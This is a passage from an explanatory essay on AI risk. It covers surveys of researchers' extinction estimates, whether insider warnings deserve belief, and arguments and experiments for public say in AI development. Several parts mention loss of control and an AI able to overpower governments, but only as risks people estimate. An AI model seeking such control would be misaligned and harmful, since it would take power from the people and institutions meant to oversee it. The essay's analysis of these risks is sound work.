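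| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction from loss of control can't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI overall. But the median answer for loss of control was twice as high. Respondents evidently didn't base these numbers on careful calculation.

Their forecasts of progress shifted even more. They gave even odds that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date moved to 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the gap of almost 70 years is hard to explain except by the wording.

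The most extreme case comes from an earlier experiment in which college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. Their estimates fell to about 1 in 15 million when they saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the researcher survey that it would be odd for respondents who meant a tiny number to write 5% when they could have written 0% or 1%. It also notes that researchers who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

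In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the UCL team (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked a different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

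The 3% does not contradict the AI Impacts results. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4% fell under "alignment and control", and merging the two categories could bring the total to 7.4%, just ahead of jobs. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges this larger group in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* But merging malicious use with misuse would give a total of about 20%, which is still well ahead.

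### How much do the missing answers matter?

In both surveys, most of the researchers invited did not reply. The share of AI Impacts respondents who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51%. If everyone who did not reply would have given a lower figure, the share among all those invited would be only 6% to 8%. If they would all have answered 10% or more, the share would be over 90%. The response rate alone therefore rules out very little, and the survey's value depends on whether those who replied resemble those who did not.

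Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggested that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. She also objected that the six venues did not include the main AI ethics conferences.

AI Impacts has fairly good evidence against the worry that alarmed people were more likely to reply. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking part, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of extinction, 5%, as the whole group. Women and people who had taken their first degree in Asia both replied less often, but this biased the results in different directions, since women expected less extreme outcomes and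 those with first degrees from Asia gave higher estimates of the risk.

The UCL survey is more exposed to this problem. Its team invited 99,516 people and reported a response rate of 7.6%, but that rate counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the number invited.

### Other experts and forecasters

The Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 American AI experts with those of the US public in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But the experts were about as likely as the public to worry that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI (56% and 58%).

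In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert said 2050, assuming it happened this century. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, said 2047. Insiders who expect superintelligence within a few years therefore expect much faster progress than the typical member of this panel.

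The panel's results also need careful reading. For an earlier question, members estimated what share of the panel would later judge progress slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported these estimates as the chances of each outcome, then corrected the report after critics pointed out the difference.

Superforecasters have also given much lower odds of disaster. In the journal version of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert said 3%. Superforecasters forecast better than most people, but they have shown this mainly on questions whose answers were known within a year or two.

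AI researchers have sometimes underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics within 27 years, but it has already helped settle one that was 87 years old. This supports what insiders say about the speed of AI more than what they say about its danger.

Opinion also differs between companies and universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. This may be because company researchers know something the academics don't, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely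 to join those companies, and 25 interviews aren't enough to tell which.

### How many insiders have backed a slowdown?

In a post that Zvi quotes, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatures on the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", including her own. She guessed that this was about 8 to 10% of all employees of frontier AI companies. OpenAI has since dismissed her in a dispute over confidential information.

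Her guess of 8% to 10% implies a total workforce of about 13,900 to 17,300 people (1,386 / 0.10 to 1,386 / 0.08). The total depends on whom one counts, since Google DeepMind is part of Google and Meta's AI researchers are a small part of Meta. The share would be 5.5% if the true total were 25,000 and 14% if it were 10,000.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on 28 July, also shows that 267 of the 1,134 signers at that point (24%) were anonymous. If that proportion held as the list grew, about 1,060 of Wang's 1,386 signers had given their names, or 6 to 8% of the workforce by her estimate.

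But signing it did not mean asking for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) described it as a request for government help in building tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it did not call for a stop or a pause. An employee could sign it and still want development to continue at full speed for another year. The share of insiders who have publicly asked for an immediate slowdown is therefore probably smaller than Wang's figure, but nobody has counted them.

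The other 90% or so are not necessarily opponents either. Some may not have seen the statement, or may dislike petitions. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, signing looked safe because OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer both signed and Anthropic endorsed the statement. But almost a quarter of the early signers withheld their names, which suggests that some did not feel safe.

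### Reasons to believe insiders

A minority can still be right, especially if it has better information, as insiders do. Their testimony is most valuable when it concerns something they could observe directly and their colleagues could deny. One example is Coxon's claim that people at Anthropic express fear in private. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

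An insider who has seen a dangerous test result can still only forecast whether superintelligence would kill everyone, because that depends on systems that don't yet exist. The forecast is better informed than an outsider's, but scientists have a mixed record of predicting the dangers of technologies they work on. The Franck committee was right about a nuclear arms race, but biologists' worst fears about recombinant DNA did not come true.

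The second reason to believe insiders is that some of them give up money to speak. Coxon forfeited shares by leaving, and people seldom give up that much money for a claim they think is false. This is good evidence that Coxon is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Insiders who warn while keeping their jobs have given up less, particularly at Anthropic, where the chief executive shares many of their fears.

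### Reasons to doubt them

The public hears mostly from insiders who are alarmed. Researchers who think everything is going fine have no reason to resign in protest, and their views rarely attract much attention. Some insiders may also have joined a company like Anthropic because they already feared AI, in which case their fear would be weak evidence about what they found there.

But self-selection can also make company researchers too calm. The people most opposed to building advanced AI don't apply, and those who are hired receive shares whose value depends on its success. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about the risks. Looking at researchers who changed their minds partly avoids this problem. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had believed that general AI was decades away, and he left Google to talk about it when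 he revised his estimate, so lifelong pessimism doesn't explain why he spoke out.

Many insiders who warn about AI know one another, read the same blogs and work on the same questions, which greatly affects how much weight their combined warnings deserve. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and that any given insider is twice as likely to warn about it if it is. Ten warnings based on independent evidence would each double the odds, raising the reader's estimate to about 98%. If the same argument had persuaded all ten insiders, their warnings would count as one and raise the estimate to just under 10%. The right estimate is somewhere in between, because colleagues who share an argument may still have seen different evidence.

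Some national security professionals have similar fears. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. These respondents are a different group from AI researchers, but the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the survey.

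Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and Hinton puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20%. Nobody can check such estimates against a long run of similar cases, and a safe decade wouldn't prove a 10% estimate wrong, since the estimate already implies that safety is the likelier outcome. The wording experiments are another reason not to take the exact figures seriously.

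A vague estimate can still matter. If the true risk were 3% instead of 10%, few people would be reassured. It would have to be far lower, perhaps the college graduates' 1 in 15 million, before society could reasonably ignore it. So it makes sense to read "more than 10%" as meaning that the speaker is seriously worried, and to ask why. Insiders could also make their judgement easier to assess by publishing forecasts that outsiders can check within a year, such as what the next models will be able to do or which safety tests they will fail.

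### Is the alarm just marketing?

Critics have long suspected that talk of extinction is a form of advertising, since a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful. Such talk might also persuade governments to pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts how Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging company Signal, and others noticed that some signatories of the 2023 letters ran AI companies and so could slow down their own work. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called one of the letters "openly regulatory interference".

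Executives have given some grounds for this suspicion. Anthropic did not sign a letter that other companies signed in July 2026 in favour of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Willison notes that Anthropic soon published its own position, in which Amodei called for a crackdown on rivals that train models on other models' outputs at industrial scale. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open models, but its safety concerns aligned with its commercial interests.

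The charge of marketing fits much less well when employees resign. Coxon gave up money and said publicly that his former employer was gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to have been an attempt to sell its products. Marketing also doesn't explain why thousands of researchers, answering AI Impacts anonymously, gave a median probability of 5% or 10% for an outcome like extinction.

A self-interested warning can still be true, so it is better to judge executives by whether they support measures that would hurt their own companies. A binding limit on the largest training runs would restrict the leading companies most, while an expensive licence for every developer would mostly hurt small ones. An executive at a leading company who asks only for the licence therefore deserves more suspicion.

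### Why reach is not evidence

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024, and 6.1 million people saw it. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team drew about a million views in February 2026. Lichtenberg compares the three and argues that the timing had changed more than the argument. By September many Americans were already angry about data centres and their electricity bills.

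In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how belief in a danger can grow a great deal without any new evidence. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Repeating a warning makes it come to mind more easily, so more people believe it and repeat it in turn. Some also join in to avoid looking callous or foolish.

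A related process, the information cascade, can affect people who reason sensibly. Suppose employees decide one after another whether to sign a letter, each with a private hunch about whether AI is dangerous. The first two think it is, and sign. The third has a hunch that it is safe, but signs because the first two disagree. Everyone after that faces the same pressure, so the hundredth signature may add almost no evidence beyond the first two.

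The original warning can be true in either process. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 100 million views are no reason to believe him more or less than Leike.

The views may not have changed many minds either. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be sampling error.

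### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

Gebru and Bender's objection to talk of extinction is partly a testable claim about attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated their concern about various risks.

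Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but left them just as concerned about present harms, so the first concern did not grow at the expense of the second.

This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that ordinary readers forget about bias once they hear about extinction. It is weaker evidence about legislators, journalists and funders. A parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing extinction can't spend the same million on auditing hiring software. Gebru and Bender could still be right about those institutions, and testing that would require tracking their agendas and budgets.

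## Why should the public or outside experts have a say in how AI is developed?

Even if AI researchers agreed on the chance of disaster, somebody would still have to decide whether the benefits were worth the risk. Knowing how to train a model does not qualify anyone to make that choice for other people. When Coxon resigned, he questioned whether private companies should make decisions that could affect the whole world, according to The Tribune's *AI researcher claims labs making 'superhuman' without enough safeguards, could end humanity*. Three years earlier, OpenAI itself had written in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), a post announcing grants for public consultation, that no "individual, company, or even country" should dictate how AI behaves.

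The case for outside control is strongest where a system could kill people who never agreed to its development. It is weaker for everyday design choices, since a user who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another. Yet companies have consulted the public about how chatbots should talk and kept decisions about pace for themselves.

### Consent to grave risk

A doctor who tests a new drug must first get informed consent from each patient, even if the drug will probably help. The developers of superintelligence would be running a much larger experiment on about 8 billion people, none of whom have been asked for permission. A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and Hubinger puts the chance above 10%.

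Taken literally, however, the medical rule would give every person on Earth a veto. It would also forbid driving, since every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk without asking them. The philosopher Robert Nozick, one of the strictest defenders of individual rights, admitted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that theories of natural rights do not specify how small a risk has to be before one person may impose it on another.

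Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, proposed a more usable test in 2003. People may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes, because pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and delivery vans, the law limits speed, and insurers compensate victims. AI development does much worse, because no insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction, and a worker who loses a job to AI may face the same risk of extinction as a shareholder who gets rich from it.

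People who ask a chatbot to fix a cover letter have not agreed to the development of superintelligence. A defender of the companies could argue that the more than a billion people who now use AI have consented by using it. John Locke argued similarly in the seventeenth century that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume answered that this was like telling a man who was carried onto a ship asleep that he consented to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Hume's answer applies even better to AI, because people who never use a chatbot face the same danger as those who do.

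A slowdown also affects people who haven't consented to it. A patient with a fatal disease might have lived if AI had produced a cure two years sooner. Many philosophers think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which would favour caution, but the patient still has a claim. Since no policy could get everyone's consent, the argument from consent supports a fair way of deciding together.

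### Judging one's own case

Locke also thought it unreasonable for people to be judges in their own cases, because self-love makes them partial. The law can create this problem even for people of good character, by limiting what a company can lose.

Suppose a company worth $200 billion could release a model that would earn it $5 billion and bring its customers $2 billion in benefits. The model also has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release leaves society $3 billion worse off on average. But the company cannot lose more than the $200 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. Because the company comes out $3 billion ahead on average, an honest executive who considers only its finances would release the model.

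The people who run AI companies would die in an extinction too, and the example leaves out conscience and reputation. Outsiders also have interests. A rival may want to delay a competitor, and a profession may want to protect its income. So an outside judge also has to have no stake in the result and be able to enforce a decision. Some companies now let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, but the company decides whom to invite and can still release a model that worries the evaluators.

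The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and then left mathematics to work on safety at OpenAI. According to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he thinks government and international bodies should examine every model before release, using tests that they keep updating and debate in public. He described current safety practice as asking a model to be good, checking whether it is, and more or less stopping there if it behaves for long enough.

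Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a qualified third party test the most powerful models for dangers in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. Amodei would limit this power to those four areas and add protections against political favouritism. He compares this to aircraft regulation, where passengers don't have to trust the manufacturer's own opinion of its planes.

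### Democratic authority

Many people argue that any technology that changes everyone's life needs democratic approval. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *After the Revolution?* (1970), discussed the principle that people affected by a decision should have a right to take part in it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* applies a version of this principle to chatbots. The organisation argues that the public needs a say in how AI behaves if it is going to shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale.

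Being affected by a decision can't be enough by itself to give someone a say in it. Nobody held a vote on the telephone or the contraceptive pill, though both changed how most people live. Nozick's counterexample was a woman choosing among several suitors. Her choice may change the rejected men's lives enormously, but that doesn't entitle them to a vote on whom she marries.

Superintelligence differs from these cases because people could not refuse it. A person can decline to own a telephone, and a rejected suitor can marry someone else, but nobody could move to a country that a superintelligence couldn't reach. In Hirschman's terms, the public has no exit and can only use its voice. An AI system that could overpower a government would also determine who rules, and even people who want very little regulation usually think citizens should decide that.

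The case for giving the public a say in AI development doesn't depend on the public knowing more than the experts. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing best what should be done gives someone the right to command others. Even an excellent doctor, for example, has no right to operate on a patient who refuses.

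Giving the public authority over AI wouldn't necessarily slow its development. Polls in which most Americans want their country to develop AI faster than China suggest that a majority might prefer to race. Anyone who argues for democratic authority has to accept that risk. The 2025 statement on superintelligence partly avoids it by demanding both strong public support and a scientific consensus on safety before anyone builds superintelligence.

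### What outsiders know

A last, practical argument is that developers know their models well but often don't know the places where people use them. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team it funded, from the Philippine news organisation Rappler, had trouble transcribing its focus groups because speech recognition tools worked poorly in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. A Filipino user would notice that problem within minutes. Outside experts such as biologists and security officers can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone grow a pathogen or break into a power station.

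Friedrich Hayek argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it. Amodei points out that this also counts against regulators, who often lack the information they need. The argument therefore supports consulting widely, but not handing every decision to one public body. A company could fully satisfy it by hiring better consultants.

Outside experts are better at estimating what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm, while the public has the better claim to decide how much danger is acceptable and who should bear it. In practice the two jobs overlap, because choosing which harms to measure involves judging which ones matter.

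### How a city council regulated Harvard

In the summer of 1976, the year after the Asilomar conference, Harvard University planned a laboratory for moderately hazardous experiments with recombinant DNA. The new federal rules allowed the work, but some Harvard biologists opposed it. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it.

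The city then set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its eight members were residents who did not work on recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a physician, the philosopher of science Sheldon Krimsky and a businessman who had once been mayor. For months they read the federal rules, visited laboratories and questioned scientists from both sides. They also staged a mock trial, in which supporters and opponents of the research argued their case with the board as jury.

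In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter conditions than the federal ones. Laboratories would have to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to monitor whether any survived in laboratory workers. In February the council passed the main recommendations as an ordinance, which set up a city committee to oversee the work and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

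The board could only advise, but the council's ordinance bound Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Federal rules at the time covered only federally funded research. The process took about seven months and did not drive the biotechnology industry away. Cambridge later became one of the industry's main centres in the world.

This is the best evidence that ordinary people can handle a technical dispute without panicking. But it is only one case, and in some respects it was an easy one. The board had detailed federal rules to start from, and the council had authority over the buildings where the dangerous work would happen. If a city banned the training of advanced AI, a company could train the same model elsewhere, and the city's residents would be no safer.

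### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, tried to let the public write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its model Claude on a "constitution", a written list of principles chosen by its employees. During training, a grader model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns to give answers like the preferred one. If members of the public wrote the principles, they could in theory change the chatbot's behaviour without knowing how to program.

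For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matching the population by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants recruited without this screening had submitted nonsense. The screening solved that problem, but it also excluded people who knew nothing about AI and might still lose their jobs to it.

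Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". They could agree, disagree or pass. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and participants could add their own after voting 30 times. The group cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project cut to 275 by removing duplicates, abuse, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant or technically impossible.

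The researchers then looked for statements that appealed to people who otherwise disagreed. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed.

Suppose one of two groups contains 80% of the participants. If 95% of the large group and 30% of the small group support a statement, it has 82% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. A statement with 86% support in each group scores about 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would pass. The method protects minorities from being outvoted by giving a small group as much influence as a large one.

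The cut-off for including public statements had no democratic basis. The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and kept the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too, partly because they worried that training might fail with a very different document. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, changing "AI should be respectful", for example, to "Choose the response that is most respectful".

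About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on accessible answers, including for people with disabilities. Two small models, trained identically except for their constitutions, did about equally well at language and mathematics. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge, and Anthropic's scored 72.4%. The public's model showed less bias than Anthropic's in all nine categories tested, which included age, religion and disability.

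That is some evidence that outsiders noticed something the company had missed. But the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* adds that using the same training prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts.

Looking for consensus also removed the questions on which people most needed a fair procedure. One rejected statement put the common good before individual rights, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two groups to enter the constitution, so the choice stayed with the company.

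The result did not bind Anthropic, but in March 2024 the company chose to add a principle on disability rights from the exercise to Claude's actual constitution. The participants helped write rules for a chatbot that already existed, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one.

### OpenAI's democratic inputs

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for a broader set of experiments. Each team would design a democratic process for setting rules for AI and try it with at least 500 people. The suggested questions included whether a chatbot should give medical advice and how it should describe the opinions of public figures. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not be binding, at least for now, and that the programme was not a substitute for regulation.

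Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and the ten winners found that people could agree more often than their politics would suggest. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines, even on vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Several teams also found that taking part made people more confident that the public could help guide AI.

Other findings were less encouraging. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so it is hard to say which day's opinion should count. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, so a cheap online panel may produce results that favour the developer. In every session of Collective Dialogues, a few people thought it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, but a majority vote overrode them.

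OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team, which in 2025 tried the idea on the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Where they differed, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the Spec.

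OpenAI's staff then adopted some of these changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. This went further than the grants, since the public's views changed a document that OpenAI uses. But the participants could not insist on any change, and the team did not show them the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

### When public and expert opinion conflict

The 2025 project also shows how the public and experts can disagree for good reasons. Many of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. For example, if someone asks for a political message aimed at young voters, a participant might find an answer that writes a good message more helpful than one that refuses. A specialist in election manipulation has to consider the same request arriving ten million times, sometimes from a foreign government.

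OpenAI's reviewers considered this kind of danger, including whether permissive rules would allow mass manipulation. The participants had judged individual answers, so they had no reason to think about it. The reviewers may well have been right to be careful. But the experts who made the final decision worked for the company, and the public had no chance to hear their argument and respond.

It would have been fairer to show the participants the evidence about manipulation and ask them again. If they changed their minds, the original disagreement was about facts. If they still preferred the permissive rule, it was about values, and the experts' knowledge would give them no special right to overrule the participants.

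### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is designed to let people reconsider an issue after learning more about it. Organisers choose members by lot, adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the evidence over several days or weekends and vote on recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended that the country liberalise its abortion law. The assembly had no power to change the constitution, but the government held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

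Belgium applied the method to AI in 2024, when it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly chosen residents met over three weekends and advised politicians on how Europe should use and regulate the technology. Unlike the participants in OpenAI's 2025 project, they could discuss AI's place in society as well as a chatbot's answers. But their recommendations were not binding, the government had not promised a referendum, and they had no control over any company.

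### Mathematicians claim a say

In September 2026, experts in mathematics demanded attention to the purpose of AI. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that thousands of agents working for 88 hours had led an unreleased model to a solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had just released related work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, accused OpenAI of rushing to work on the problem after hearing about their research, and of copying their approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

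Three days later, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that mathematicians value a hard problem mainly for the understanding people gain by working on it. A professor may assign a problem to train a student, and a good proof can take years of talks and simplification before it reaches a textbook. Companies that treat problems as a benchmark get the answer but skip this work. The signatories also objected to rushed announcements that failed to credit earlier work.

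The medallists' claim to a say is based on their knowledge of mathematics and doesn't depend on any risk of extinction. They know what their field needs to train the next generation, and AI companies depend on work that mathematicians have already done. Mathematicians would also have to check and explain whatever the machines produce. But the declaration didn't ask for a veto or propose a body to enforce its requests. It said only that mathematicians, companies and society had to address the problem urgently.

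More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by 16 September, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), who also holds a Fields Medal, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but rejected the idea that understanding is its one true goal. He argued that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, and he didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong.

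Two more critics replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind called understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and argued that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, was surprised that anyone had expected companies to share mathematicians' goals. He pointed out that universities had spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produced.

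Experts who speak out may also not represent their field. The twenty-five prize-winners were not a random sample of mathematicians, and Tao regretted that they had lacked time to consult more widely. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which came out of a community initiative that June. The general public might also disagree with both groups. Most people would probably want a machine-made proof that led to a cheaper electricity grid, even if no human understood the proof.

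The declaration did not bind anyone. On 6 October, less than four weeks later, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers at once. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, welcomed some of the ideas but called the papers "atrociously written" and said that some were wrong. Calegari advised mathematicians to work on hiring, publishing and teaching, which they control, instead of trying to influence trillion-dollar companies. That is sensible for mathematicians, who can change their own journals, but if the danger is extinction, the public has no equivalent area to work on instead.

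### Objections

Most people know little about AI, but they could learn enough to help decide how it is developed. Few voters could explain how reinforcement learning works, and the screening in Anthropic's experiment suggests that uninformed participants are a real difficulty. But juries decide complicated fraud trials after hearing from experts, and the Cambridge board did something similar with molecular biology. Its members needed months of study, so their success is little evidence that a ten-minute online poll would work. A panel should be asked what level of risk would justify stopping a project, not how to secure a data centre.

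Slowness is a more serious problem. Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task models can handle was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would almost quadruple in the seven months that Cambridge took. A panel that had to approve each model would always be reviewing an old one. Acting early is also risky, because people who write rules before they understand a danger may regulate the wrong thing. Anthropic gave this reason for supporting only transparency laws at first.

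A panel could avoid some of the delay by setting conditions in advance. It might, for instance, bar companies from releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Technical staff could then test each new model against that rule in days or weeks, and the panel would meet again only when the rule needed changing. The testers would have a lot of power, because they would decide what counts as substantial help.

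The industry could also influence those testers and the panels themselves. OpenAI's 2023 announcement listed manipulation by special interests among the dangers, along with "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people only for appearances. Choosing members by lot helps, because lobbyists can't know in advance whom to approach, but the organisers still choose the question, the briefing papers and the witnesses. One way to detect participation washing is to ask whether the participants could have said no. The council in Cambridge could have kept the laboratory closed, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's participants could at most have asked for changes to how a chatbot behaves.

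Critics of Coxon argued that if only American companies accepted restrictions, Chinese companies could overtake them. Coxon answered that governments and companies should coordinate so that no one has to stop alone, which meets the objection only if China takes part. Still, the objection is about what to decide and leaves open who should decide it. A government could present the risk of falling behind China to a citizens' assembly as part of the evidence, and the assembly might find it convincing.

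The objection I find in the background of all these disputes is that democracies already have a way of deciding.

Voters elect legislators, and legislators can regulate AI companies whenever they choose. If legislators hear the warnings and prefer light rules, a person who dislikes the outcome can't simply call it undemocratic. A thousand people recruited by a survey company have a much weaker mandate than a parliament.

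Much of this is right, and it is a reason not to let panels overrule elected governments. But legislators can only decide about what they know, and companies hold most of the information about unreleased models. Elections also bundle AI with taxes, immigration and everything else, so a vote for a candidate shows little about what the voter thinks of superintelligence. And the American government answers to only about 4% of the world's population, though everyone else would face the same risk from a model trained in California. Their only formal say is through whatever international agreements their own governments can negotiate.

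## Why do some researchers resign in protest while others stay?

Since 2023, many AI researchers have quit and told the public why. When David Robinson left OpenAI in autumn 2026, he admitted that resignation announcements like his had become "something of a cliché", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Many colleagues who share their concerns have stayed. The two groups disagree mostly about how much one person can achieve inside a company and whether working there makes that person partly responsible for what it builds.

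### Ten departures

The view counts below come from Lichtenberg for Leike and Sharma, and from Axios' *Scoop* (9 September) and Forlini (10 September) for Coxon. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match or outperform people at a wide range of tasks.

| Who left | Stated reason | Request | Known price | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer, Google, May 2023 | To discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google | No further scaling until scientists know whether they can control AI | None disclosed | Interview in *The New York Times* |
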